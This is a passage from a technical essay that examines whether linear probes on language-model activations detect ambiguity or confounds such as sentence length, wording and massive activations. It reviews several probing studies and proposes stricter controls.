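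However, the timing doesn't prove that the signal travels from the noun to the end of the prompt. The model could also combine the subject, object and noun directly at the last token, only more slowly. Stopping the last token from attending to the noun and the full stop between layers 6 and 12 would test whether its probe still works without them. Karamolegkou and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results show where the label can be decoded but not how that information reached each position.

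Comparing the probes with the models' own answers also favors the probes. Each probe learned from about 114 labelled examples, and so picked up the convention that odd sentences count as clear. The models answered without seeing any examples. A fairer comparison would include some labelled sentences in the prompt.

### Ambiguity, instruments or oddness?

All 142 sentences are variations of a single original, so a random split puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. Five of the plotted sentences end in "camera", including "Jenny saw Alex with the camera" and "Alex saw Jenny with the camera", and all five are ambiguous by the construction rules. A random split will almost always put at least one of them in the training set. "Box", "dress" and "suitcase" also recur, always in clear sentences. A probe could therefore do well on these sentences by learning which final nouns are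 viewing instruments, without representing two attachments.

That can't explain everything, though. The noun's vector at layer 0 should already show whether it names an instrument, yet the probes failed there, probably because many ambiguous sentences and many clear ones end in "telescope". "The teacher saw the woman with the telescope" is ambiguous, while "The ocean saw the woman with the telescope" and "The man saw the popcorn with the telescope" count as clear. A probe can sort these correctly only if the state at the last noun includes something about the subject or the object.

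The probe may be detecting something other than ambiguity, however. A simple rule would get most of the labels right: a sentence is ambiguous if one person sees another and the last noun is a viewing instrument, and clear otherwise. The ambiguous sentences resemble the original and make ordinary sense, while the clear ones either end in a noun that isn't a viewing instrument or are odd, and a few are barely grammatical ("The man saw the smitten with the telescope"). To predict text, language models need to track how well words fit together, and a probe could use that information to separate the two groups.

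The results at the first verb are direct evidence that probes can predict the label from something other than ambiguity. The vector at "saw" can't depend on how the sentence ends, yet probes there reached 0.65 for Gemma and 0.70 for Llama-3 in a middle layer. If the label depended only on the attachment of the final phrase, these probes should have done no better than chance. They presumably did better because "The vase saw" and "The popcorn saw" occur only in sentences labeled "clear". With 142 sentences these figures are imprecise, and a slight majority of one label could account for part of the excess over 0.5.

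Karamolegkou and colleagues suspect memorisation, which is also plausible because many of the original sentences are on public websites. When they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations varied most, no single direction represented ambiguity. This is weak evidence for memorisation, because the method finds variation of any kind and would miss a small but consistent difference. Some of the models' written answers are more direct evidence. When asked about "The guy saw the girl with the telescope", Qwen gave readings about a man and a woman, the words used in the textbook sentence.

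### Splits that would separate the explanations

Holding out whole nouns would help. If no training sentence contains "camera", the probe can't classify the camera sentences by detecting that word. It could still detect viewing instruments in general, because the vectors for "camera" and "binoculars" are probably similar.

A stricter test would train the probe on the telescope family and test it on another original sentence and its variants. AmbAdv contains suitable originals, such as "She fed her cat food" and "The captain ordered the old men and women of the ship", neither of which involves looking through an instrument. Success on these families would rule out the instrument explanation. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports a comparable transfer between domains for underspecified questions. But random words make the other AmbAdv families odd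 too, so a probe that detects oddness could also pass the stricter test.

To exclude oddness, the clear sentences must be as natural as the ambiguous ones, and no single word should predict the label. Four sentences illustrate how this could work:

| | with the binoculars | with the feather |
|---|---|---|
| The man saw the woman … | ambiguous | clear |
| The man tickled the woman … | clear | ambiguous |

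Suppose that the probe's score were just a contribution *v* from the verb plus a contribution *n* from the noun, with a positive total meaning "ambiguous". To get all four right, it would need

v(saw) + n(binoculars) > 0 and v(tickled) + n(feather) > 0,

v(saw) + n(feather) < 0 and v(tickled) + n(binoculars) < 0.

The two sums in the first line have the same total as the two in the second, and this total can't be both positive and negative. So a linear probe could succeed only if the model had already combined the verb with the noun.

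Even then, the probe might detect only that the noun is a suitable instrument for the verb. Sentences like "The man saw the woman with his own eyes" would settle this, because the instrument fits but only one reading is plausible. A probe that detects only suitable instruments would classify them as ambiguous. The experiment needs many verbs and nouns, with some of both held out, but no new technique.

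To address memorisation, researchers need material that can't be in any textbook. Regneri and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes or children's stories in which an invented word replaced two unrelated real ones, for example "structalade" for both "structure" and "marmelade". The models' activations distinguished the two meanings according to context. Context usually indicates which meaning applies in those texts, so the experiment tests whether models resolve an ambiguity, not whether they mark one that remains open. A probing study could test the latter by putting invented homonyms into sentences that leave both meanings possible.

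### A baseline that sees only the words

An easier check is to train a second classifier on the words alone. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) did this for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. A question like "What is the man holding?" is ambiguous only if the picture shows more than one man who could be meant, so a classifier shouldn't be able to predict the label from the wording alone.

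On the AQuA dataset, a classifier that used only weighted word counts from the question, without the picture, was right on 83.7% of the test items, half of which were ambiguous. A linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt was right on 93.8%. The probe already reached 88.8% in cross-validation at layer 0, and Riedler and colleagues suspect that surface cues in the language explain this. On ClearVQA, word counts gave 59.2% and the probe 77.2%, with only 63.9% at layer 0. The ClearVQA result is better evidence that the model computes something about ambiguity, despite the lower score, because the probe beats word counts by 18 points there and by only 10 on AQuA.

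Karamolegkou and colleagues report no such baseline. Their probing fails at layer 0, but this is only partly reassuring because they measured single tokens before any information had passed between positions. A classifier given all the words in the sentence might do much better. Until someone tests one on the same 142 sentences, it is unclear how much of the 0.9 score depends on more than vocabulary.

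### Looking in the intermediate layers

In *Where Do LLMs Encode the Knowledge to Assess the Ambiguity?*, presented at the computational linguistics conference COLING, Park and Kim (2025) trained a classifier on activations from an intermediate layer of a model. They wanted to detect inputs with several correct answers before the model gives just one of them.

They expected the signal in the intermediate layers because earlier research on classification tasks had found that an ambiguous example tends to lie close to clear examples of each label it could take in those layers. In the higher layers, this is not always true. The pair about John and Anna, for instance, might start out near both "neutral" and "contradiction" and later move towards one of them, in which case a classifier that uses only the final layer would miss the ambiguity.

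Park and Kim found that a classifier detected ambiguous prompts better from intermediate layers than from the final layer. They also proposed a way to train the classifier without ambiguity labels, which most datasets lack. This makes the approach more practical, but the classifier is open to the same doubts as any other probe.

The other probes gave only partly similar results. Riedler and colleagues got their best cross-validation results at layers 22 and 23, well before the end of the model, but in the telescope sentences, accuracy at the last noun kept rising towards the later layers. The tasks may explain the difference. A model that has to name one label may drop the alternatives before it answers, whereas Karamolegkou and colleagues asked about ambiguity itself, so the relevant information stayed useful to the end.

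Choosing the best of several dozen layers also favours the intermediate ones, because there are many of them and only one final layer, so some will score well by luck. Riedler and colleagues chose their layers by cross-validation on the training data. Accuracy fell from 80.2% in cross-validation to 77.2% on separate test data for ClearVQA, and from 95.1% to 93.8% for AQuA, so an intermediate layer's advantage of a point or two would mean little without separate test data.

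## Do probes on questions detect ambiguity, or the length and wording that go with it?

Probes detect ambiguity even better in questions than in the telescope sentences, and a single activation value may be enough to detect it. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, linear probes separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with 90.7 to 97.1% accuracy in the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B.

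The questions come from two datasets. The ambiguous items from AmbigQA were original questions such as "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?", which leaves the sport open. Human annotators rewrote them to produce the clear items, such as "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" SituatedQA contains questions whose answers depend on a time or place. One ambiguous item was "Who was the president in 1989?", and its clear version was "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?"

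For each question, the researchers averaged the layer 14 activation vectors of all the tokens into one vector. They trained a logistic regression probe on 400 questions of each kind and tested it on 1,000 others of each kind. They call each dimension of the residual stream a neuron. To find the neurons that mattered most to the probe, they ranked them by the size of their probe weights, added random noise to the top few and measured how far the accuracy fell. They identified one neuron in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama, and named them ambiguity-encoding neurons. A new probe that used only these neurons was nearly as accurate as the full one.

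| Model | Ambiguity-encoding neurons | Dataset | Full probe (%) | These neurons only (%) | Best method without a probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2070 | AmbigQA | 93.3 | 90.3 | 59.5 |
| | | SituatedQA | 94.1 | 92.4 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | AmbigQA | 90.7 | 88.6 | 60.3 |
| | | SituatedQA | 95.4 | 94.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 1995 | AmbigQA | 95.3 | 92.0 | 55.8 |
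| | | SituatedQA | 97.1 | 96.9 | 61.3 |

The last column shows the best result from four other methods. Guessing would give 50%. Three of the methods prompt the model to label the question or to choose between answering and asking for clarification. The fourth measures how much the entropy of the model's output falls after the model rewrites the question. Unlike the probes, none of these methods learned from the 800 labelled training questions, so the comparison favours the probes, as it did with the telescope sentences.

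The same neurons ranked highest on both datasets, and a probe fitted on one dataset also worked on the other. Accuracy levelled off before layer 5, and Gemma's single neuron passed 90% by layer 2. The researchers conclude that models recognise ambiguity early and encode it in a compact form that generalises across domains. They also steered these neurons to make the models decline more questions, but this tests whether the models use the neurons rather than whether the neurons detect ambiguity.

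### The clear questions are longer

The rewrites resolve the ambiguity by adding words, such as "NBA" and "in" to the basketball question and "in Russia" to the question about the president. If most rewrites are longer than most originals, a probe could score well just by detecting length. Averaging the activations over all tokens makes length unusually easy to detect.

In many models, a few entries of the residual stream are far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call these massive activations and define them roughly as entries whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, an older model from Meta, the largest magnitude is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. Massive activations occur in the same few dimensions whatever the input. They typically appear at the first token, and in some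 models also at full stops, commas or words such as "and" and "of".

The values of these very large activations hardly change from one text to another. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B's performance collapsed when they set four of them to zero, but stayed the same when they set them to their average values. The model depends on these activations being large, but they apparently act as constants.

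In Mistral-7B, massive activations occur in dimension 2070, which is also the model's ambiguity-encoding neuron. Apple has published the locations of "super weights", individual parameters with an outsized effect on a model, and the one in Mistral-7B also feeds into dimension 2070. Both findings are for version 0.1 of Mistral-7B, whereas the probes used the instruction-tuned version 0.3. However, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations largely keep their positions after instruction tuning. They also found one in dimension 2070 of Mixtral, a larger model from the same company. Since Mistral-7B has 4,096 dimensions, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

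### How an average can turn a constant into a measure of length

Suppose that dimension 2070 has the value C at the first token and ordinary values x₂, …, x_T at the others. Its average over the T tokens of the prompt is

(C + x₂ + … + x_T) / T ≈ C / T

If C is 1,000, the average is about 100 for ten tokens and 71 for fourteen, so four extra tokens lower it by about 29. If ambiguity raised the value at each of the other tokens by 1, the average would rise by less than 1. A probe that uses only this average therefore measures mostly length.

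C can't carry information about the question. Tokenizers usually put a special marker at the beginning of the text, and no later token can affect the vector there. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that in Mistral-7B, adding this marker moves the spike from the first full stop to the marker.

This explanation is an inference from two separate lines of research, and no one appears to have tested it. It would also account for several other results:

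- The signal appears early and persists. Massive activations form in layer 2 of Mistral-7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that they arise in one or two early blocks of several Llama and Qwen models and stay nearly constant until close to the end. Layer 14, where the researchers fitted their main probes, is well within that range.
- The probe transfers between datasets. The clear questions in both datasets have added words, so a cut-off for length that works on one should work reasonably well on the other.
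- The ambiguity-encoding neurons have the largest differences in average activation between the two kinds of question. Any dimension that varies with 1,000/T would show a large difference, because ordinary entries vary by only a small fraction as much.

The match is unconfirmed for Llama and Gemma, although both models have massive activations. In Llama 3 8B, Oh and colleagues found them at the beginning marker from layer 2 onwards, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that 99.77% of the tokens in the vocabulary produce a spike when placed first. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found massive activations in Gemma 7B, but only when the input included the beginning marker.

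Owen and colleagues also tested whether these spikes behave as constants. In Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3, replacing the spikes with their average values left predictions on Wikipedia text as good as before, but setting the spikes to zero ruined the predictions.

The length explanation covers Llama and Gemma only if the spikes lie in Llama's dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062 and in Gemma's dimension 1995. This still needs to be checked, which would take one run of each model. Massive activations usually occur in a small group of dimensions that spike together, and Llama's three neurons at least fit that pattern.

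### Is the difference in length large enough?

The accuracy of a detector that uses only length is limited by how much the lengths of ambiguous and clear questions overlap. Suppose that both groups' lengths are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and that the clear questions are δ tokens longer on average. The best cut-off then classifies a share Φ(δ / 2σ) of the questions correctly, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For Mistral's single neuron to reach 90.3% on AmbigQA by length alone, δ would have to be about 2.6σ. If σ were two tokens, the clear questions would need to be about five tokens longer on average. With the same σ, Gemma's 96.9% on SituatedQA would require a difference of about seven and a half tokens.

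Those differences are large for such short questions. The two examples gain only two words each, and a gap of two tokens would give an accuracy of 69% under the same assumptions. If the real gap is that small, length can't be the full explanation. Mistral may have further spikes at commas or at words like "of", and the average would then also depend on which words a question contains.

Counting the tokens in the 2,000 test questions would show whether length is enough to explain the neuron's score on AmbigQA. If a simple cut-off on the count is right about 90% of the time, the score is no evidence that the model represents ambiguity. Another test would be to leave the first token out of the average and fit the probe again. If the neuron's score then falls to chance, it depended on the spike. If the score stays high, the length explanation is wrong. *Sparse Neurons* includes neither test and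 has no baseline that uses only length or word counts.

In the paper's one relevant control, the researchers tested the probes that use only the ambiguity-encoding neurons on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of mostly unambiguous quiz questions. The probes classified 88.7 to 98.5% of these as clear, so they evidently don't label every question from a new source as ambiguous. But quiz questions tend to be long because their writers fill them with clues, so a length detector would also classify most of them as clear.

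A better control would include short, clear questions and long, ambiguous ones, because a probe that detects only length would misclassify both. For example, "What is the capital of France?" is short and clear. "Who won the most valuable player award at the All-Star game held in 2018?" is longer than the rewrite with "NBA" in it, but still doesn't specify the sport.

Probes may also detect differences in wording. People typed AmbigQA's original questions into a search engine, whereas annotators wrote the clear versions. One of the ambiguous questions in the paper asks about the prime minister "of iraq", with a small i. If annotators capitalised names more carefully, a probe could use capital letters as well as the added years, places and league names. The full probes beat the restricted ones by up to 3.3 percentage points, and these cues could explain that gain as easily as ambiguity could.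 The word-count classifier did well on questions about pictures using a cue of this kind.

Even if the averaged vector contains a real ambiguity signal, the model may not have that signal available in the same form, because the researchers computed the average themselves and no single token position holds it.

### Probes for missing information

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, took their activations from the last token of the prompt, so a spike at the first token can't enter their probes through an average. They also compared the probes with word counts. However, their probes detect unanswerable questions, which only partly overlap with ambiguous ones. They used six datasets, two for each of three reasons why a question might have no answer:

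- The question leaves something out. SUM and UMWP contain maths problems, some of which lack a necessary piece of information.
- The passage leaves something out. In SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, the model has to answer from a text that may not contain the answer.
- Nobody knows the answer. SelfAware and KUQ include questions such as "Did we invent math or discover it?"

The first group is the closest to underspecified questions, but the two still differ. A problem that asks how much money a baker made without giving the price of a muffin has one meaning and no answer, while "Who was the president in 1989?" has a different correct answer for each country. Questions in the second group can be clear. A probe that works on these datasets may therefore detect that something is missing without detecting that a prompt has several readings.

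Kamiński and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. Within a dataset, the probes' average AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across models, but it was at chance (0.47 to 0.52) when the labels were randomly shuffled.

The strongest results come from two datasets made of minimal pairs. In SUM, a small edit makes an answerable maths problem unanswerable. In MuSiQue, both versions have the same question, but the unanswerable one has a similar paragraph without the answer in place of one the model needs. A classifier using only weighted word counts scored 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue. Across the four maths and passage datasets, the probes scored 0.44 to 0.72 higher than word counts.

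Minimal pairs can produce a score as far below chance as 0.24. The two versions of a problem have almost the same words but opposite labels, so when one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a word-count classifier tends to give the test version the training version's label, which is wrong. The probes avoided this error, so the activations they read must contain information about how the words fit together.

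Word counts don't rule out length as an explanation, however. They are usually scaled so that every text has the same total weight, which hides most differences in length, and a maths problem with a fact removed may be a few words shorter than the original. Length is less of a concern for MuSiQue, where one paragraph replaces another and neither version has an obvious reason to be longer.

### Does the signal carry over to other kinds of question?

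Kamiński and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets without any refitting. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the six models.

| Trained and tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The two maths datasets, in both directions | 0.77–0.97 |
| The two passage datasets, in both directions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, in both directions | 0.38–0.94 |
| Maths and MuSiQue, in both directions | 0.17–0.90 |
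| SelfAware, then SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

The probes transferred well between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason. When the reasons differed, the results depended heavily on the model and the layer. For each model, Kamiński and colleagues used the layer where probes did best when trained and tested on the same dataset. With four datasets, the lowest AUROC between maths and SQuAD 2.0 was 0.66. When they added MuSiQue and KUQ, the best layer changed in three models (from layer 20 to layer 29 in Qwen3.5-9B, for example), and the lowest AUROC fell to 0.38. A score that far below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank answerable questions as more unanswerable than the questions that really were unanswerable. These results make it hard to argue that the models have one general direction for "this can't be answered".

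Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer scored about 0.995 within SelfAware but did little better than chance on the SUM maths problems. The probes may have learned differences in wording, so this gap is weak evidence that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "information is missing". A classifier that uses only word counts scores 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, because the answerable questions in both come from collections of factual questions and the unanswerable ones come from elsewhere. When trained on either dataset, it also scores 0.89 to 0.91 on the other.

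The transfer of the ambiguity-encoding neurons between AmbigQA and SituatedQA may also reflect how the datasets were built, rather than a general ambiguity signal. In both datasets as used here, the clear questions are the ones with added detail. Even a classifier with no access to a model's activations can transfer between two datasets built in the same way.

To reduce the influence of wording, Kamiński and colleagues predicted the activations from word counts, subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on the remainder. These probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92 within SelfAware, so vocabulary did not account for the whole signal. Transfer from SelfAware to SUM improved in all six models, rising from 0.51 to 0.80 in Gemma 4 12B. Three models passed 0.65, the threshold the researchers had set for transfer, while the other three reached only 0.53 to 0.63.

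The original probes had probably relied on wording unrelated to whether a maths problem is complete. Once that wording was removed, some of them picked up a signal that the two datasets share. So wording can hide a shared signal as well as create a false one, and poor transfer isn't good evidence that two representations are separate. Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether the models represent "nobody knows" separately.

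### Probes in conversations

An ambiguity detector would be most useful in a conversation, where the user can supply what is missing. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time. In one, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. The model can't work out how much she raises until the user has given all these facts. A fixed rule labels each of the 1,661 points in the conversations as underspecified or answerable.

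Probes trained on single questions mostly failed here. In three of the four models tested, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and late layers. Probes trained on the conversations reached 0.925 to 0.935, but a predictor given only the turn's position in the conversation does about as well (0.934), because later turns are more likely to be answerable.

To reduce this effect, the researchers compared only points with the same turn number. The probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81, depending on the model, while a word-count classifier given only the user's turns scored 0.79. The activations contain information about whether the task is complete, but the probes recover no more of it than the word-count classifier gets from the text. The probes may still be good enough to decide when a model should ask a question, as Kamiński and colleagues tried, since a detector can be useful whatever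 it relies on, but they don't show that the model has identified what is missing.

### What a convincing ambiguity probe would need

Correcting for wording or format after the fact has limits. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means choosing the best explanation for observations). Each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate. They then removed everything in the activations that they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

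They conclude that the probe had detected only the format of the task. The fall in accuracy isn't enough to establish this. Each benchmark is paired with exactly one kind of reasoning, so removing the benchmark from the activations also removes the label. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model did represent the three kinds of reasoning differently. The experiment does show that a dataset with one source per label can't separate reasoning from format. The AmbigQA questions have the same problem, since every ambiguous question is an original and every clear one is a rewrite, and no statistical correction can fix that without better data.

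A convincing test of an ambiguity probe would need:

1. Ambiguous and clear questions from the same source. Search questions that annotators judge clear as they stand could supply clear originals. Annotators could also write longer versions of ambiguous questions that leave the ambiguity in place.
2. Similar lengths in both groups, along with the score of a classifier that knows only the number of tokens.
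3. A word-count classifier trained and tested on the same questions as the probe. Minimal pairs are especially useful here because the words alone give little away.
4. Activations that don't include the first token, whether from the last token or from an average over the rest. Rescaling each token's vector to the same size before averaging would not be enough. In a vector of 4,096 numbers with one dominant entry, the normalisation that Mistral and Llama use would bring that entry to about 64, and the average would still vary as 64/T.
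5. A test on a dataset with different shortcuts, using the same probe and a layer chosen from the training data alone. AmbAdv would be a hard test for a probe trained on AmbigQA, because its clear sentences differ from the ambiguous ones by substituted words and so have nearly the same length.
6. Clear questions that the model can't answer, either because the passage lacks the answer or because the model doesn't know the fact. A probe that flags these as ambiguous is detecting missing information or ignorance.
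7. Random directions as a comparison, if the researchers go on to steer the model. When Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B along the directions between kinds of reasoning, their measure of recovered accuracy was 40.0%, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. The reported p-value of 0.286 means that five of the 20 random directions did at least as well.

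## What would it mean for activations to hold several readings at once?

Even a probe that passed all of these tests would show only that activations mark a prompt as ambiguous, not that they contain its readings. For a sentence like "The man saw the woman with the telescope", there are three main hypotheses:

- Mixture: the activations carry information about both readings of this prompt, perhaps with more weight on one.
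- Commitment: on any one prompt, the activations represent a single reading. Which one it is depends on the wording, so it can differ between similar prompts.
- Neutral state: the activations represent neither reading. They encode which words are likely to come next, and a reading emerges only if later words require one.

To compare them, researchers could train a probe on unambiguous sentences to tell whether the man used the object or the woman had it. They could then apply the probe to ambiguous sentences, look for features specific to each reading, and change the activations to see what happens.

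| | Mixture | Commitment | Neutral state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Intermediate values on each sentence | Values near one end or the other on each sentence | Nothing beyond what the next-word probabilities reveal |
| Features | Features for both readings active on the same prompt | Features for one reading active | Features for likely next words only |
| Interventions | Weakening one reading shifts later answers towards the other | Weakening the active reading doesn't bring out the other | Changes affect later answers only through the next word |

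Researchers have to check the probe's value for each sentence. If the activations hold only "the man used it" on seven sentences out of ten and only the other reading on the rest, the average value is 0.7, just as it would be if every sentence held a 70:30 mixture. Even an intermediate value on a single sentence isn't conclusive, because a probe can also give one when it detects no information about either reading. A model could also hold a mixture in an early layer and only one reading in a later one, so a result applies only to the layers and tokens tested.

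### Why the probability of continuations doesn't decide it

Suppose an ideal predictor gives a weight of 0.7 to the man using the telescope and 0.3 to the woman having it. The next word is "adjusting", which has a probability of 0.01 if the man used the telescope and 0.20 if the woman had it. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives

0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 and 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.060.

The sum, 0.067, is the predictor's probability for "adjusting" before the word appears. Dividing each product by the sum gives the new weights, about 0.10 for the man using the telescope and 0.90 for the woman having it, so this one word reverses the preference.

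A model with a mixture could arrive at 0.067 in this way. A model with a neutral state could also give 0.067 if it had learned that "adjusting" follows sentences like this one 6.7% of the time. A model that commits to one reading would give 0.01 on some sentences and 0.20 on others, which also average 0.067 with a 70:30 split. Even a value of 0.067 on a single sentence wouldn't rule out commitment, because researchers don't know what probability the model gives the word under each reading. A model committed to the man using the telescope may still leave some probability for words that fit the woman having it. A model could therefore pass the continuation test that Liu and colleagues ran on AmbiEnt under any of the three hypotheses.

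The mixture and neutral-state hypotheses differ when the next word is equally likely under both readings but later words are not. For example, a full stop might be equally likely under both, but the answer to "Who had the telescope?" depends on the reading. A mixture would keep its weights on the two readings past the full stop. A transformer with a neutral state could also answer the question, by attending back to the sentence and working out a reading then, so a sensible answer doesn't prove that the earlier activations contained one.

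### Belief states in small transformers

To check whether activations carry the right weights, researchers need data for which they can calculate those weights. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated such data with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current hidden state, but can calculate a probability for each one. This set of probabilities is the belief state. After a token x, the ideal update is

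η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where η is the row of current probabilities and T(x) contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The bottom line adds up the entries of ηT(x), so that the new probabilities sum to 1. The telescope calculation is the special case in which the hidden state is the reading and never changes. T(x) then has 0.01 and 0.20 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

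One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. The ideal belief after any sequence of tokens is a probability for each hidden state. These three probabilities sum to 1, so each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token and used linear regression to map its 64-number residual stream to the ideal beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, although the hidden states were not in its training data. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent all the activations to the centre of the triangle.

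Tests on Mess3 can't rule out a neutral state, because its next-token probabilities determine the belief state exactly. Tests on a second process, Random-Random-XOR, can rule it out because many of that process's 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. The process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. A transformer that encoded only next-token probabilities would merge the belief states that share them. Instead, the distances between the transformer's representations closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The close match appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers, so a probe on one layer could miss a mixture that the model represents.

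Much of this doesn't carry over to natural language. The processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English text, and there would be too many for the residual stream to give each its own dimension, so a language model would have to compress its beliefs. Training also strongly rewarded the small transformers for tracking the hidden state, since it mattered for nearly every later token, whereas who has the telescope may make no difference to the rest of a text. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their models use the beliefs or how the models compute them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later described an algorithm by which attention can carry out a constrained form of the update.

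### From toy data towards language

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, kept the known hidden state but made the text more realistic. Jerpelea steered Gemma 2 2B along one of eight sparse autoencoder directions as it wrote ordinary text. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text. A linear map from its activations to the ideal beliefs reached an R² of 0.49, far below the fits on toy data. A control model, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the ring text. Most of the signal therefore came from recognising the style of recent words, and only a little from knowing which direction could follow which.

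*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six ordinary pretrained open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The models had no special training for this and had to work out each process from the letters. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four process families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities did, which is evidence against a neutral state. The high scores call for some caution because sequences with only short-range structure also gave surprisingly high values in three of the process families.

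Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten letters with another one, and the model's output moved towards the probabilities implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. But changing the belief also changes the next-letter probabilities it implies, and that change alone could explain the shift. It is unresolved whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions, as it would if the model used the mixture rather than just representing it.

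### Prompts that mix several tasks

Ambiguity about which task to do is closer to ordinary use. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that mixed worked examples of several tasks in random order, then added a new question. In one set, all the examples were additions, but 20 gave the answer in numerals, 20 in English, 20 in French and 20 in Spanish. Each example followed one task, but the final line, "91 + 83 →", didn't indicate which one to apply.

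On one such prompt, Llama-3 70B gave one of the four correct answers a probability of 52% and each of the others between 11 and 22%. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B also typically gave appreciable probability to at least two tasks, though all three models favoured some tasks in ways that the mix of examples didn't explain. GPT-3.5, for example, gave much more probability to naming a country's capital than to naming its continent or capitalising its name.

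Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on prompts that mixed examples of six operations on two-digit numbers, such as doubling and squaring. Larger models generally had more of the six correct answers among their six most likely outputs, and their probabilities matched the mix of examples more closely.

Models can do this without having been trained on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with about 86 million parameters from scratch on prompts that each contained a single task, such as copying the second character of a string. When half of the examples in a new prompt called for the second character and half for the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5. When they changed the proportions, the probabilities changed accordingly.

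An ideal update would give the more common task much more weight than 0.55. Suppose each example is 20 times as probable under the task it follows as under the other. With eleven examples of one task and nine of the other, the evidence favours the more common task by 20¹¹ / 20⁹ = 400 to 1. A predictor that assumes one task per prompt, as was always true in this model's training, would therefore give that task a weight of 0.998. The model seems to average over the examples instead of weighing two explanations of the whole prompt. This fits a conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) that the model's internal summary of a task is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

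That summary, called a task vector, is taken from the model's activations and can make the model perform the task without seeing the examples. In Llama-3 8B, Xiong and colleagues found that task vectors from mixed prompts lay between those from single-task prompts, at positions that reflected the proportions of the tasks in the prompt. When they patched a weighted average of two single-task vectors into runs on new questions, the model gave probability to both tasks' answers. The vector can't have been just a list of likely next words, because it came from other questions with other answers. Still, patching produced more irrelevant answers than real mixed prompts did, and the probabilities followed the weights less closely. A simple average of task vectors is therefore at best part of the explanation.

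Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, connected the two lines of research. They trained small transformers on sequences that each came from one of three sources, such as three differently loaded dice. The activations were close to a weighted average of three task vectors, and the weights tracked the ideal probabilities of the sources. When they set new weights, the output moved towards the predictions those weights implied.

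In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weight of one of three personas rose from 1/3 when the prompt listed none of its statements to 0.95 when it listed 128. This part of the work involved no intervention. The scheme broke down for sequences with a hidden string of matching brackets, where the model kept track of the whole bracket history. Sentence structure has long-range dependencies too, so it's unclear whether the scheme would work for ambiguity about what "with the telescope" modifies.

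### A weighted average or separate subspaces?

A mixture of two readings could have the form

h = p₁·v₁ + p₂·v₂

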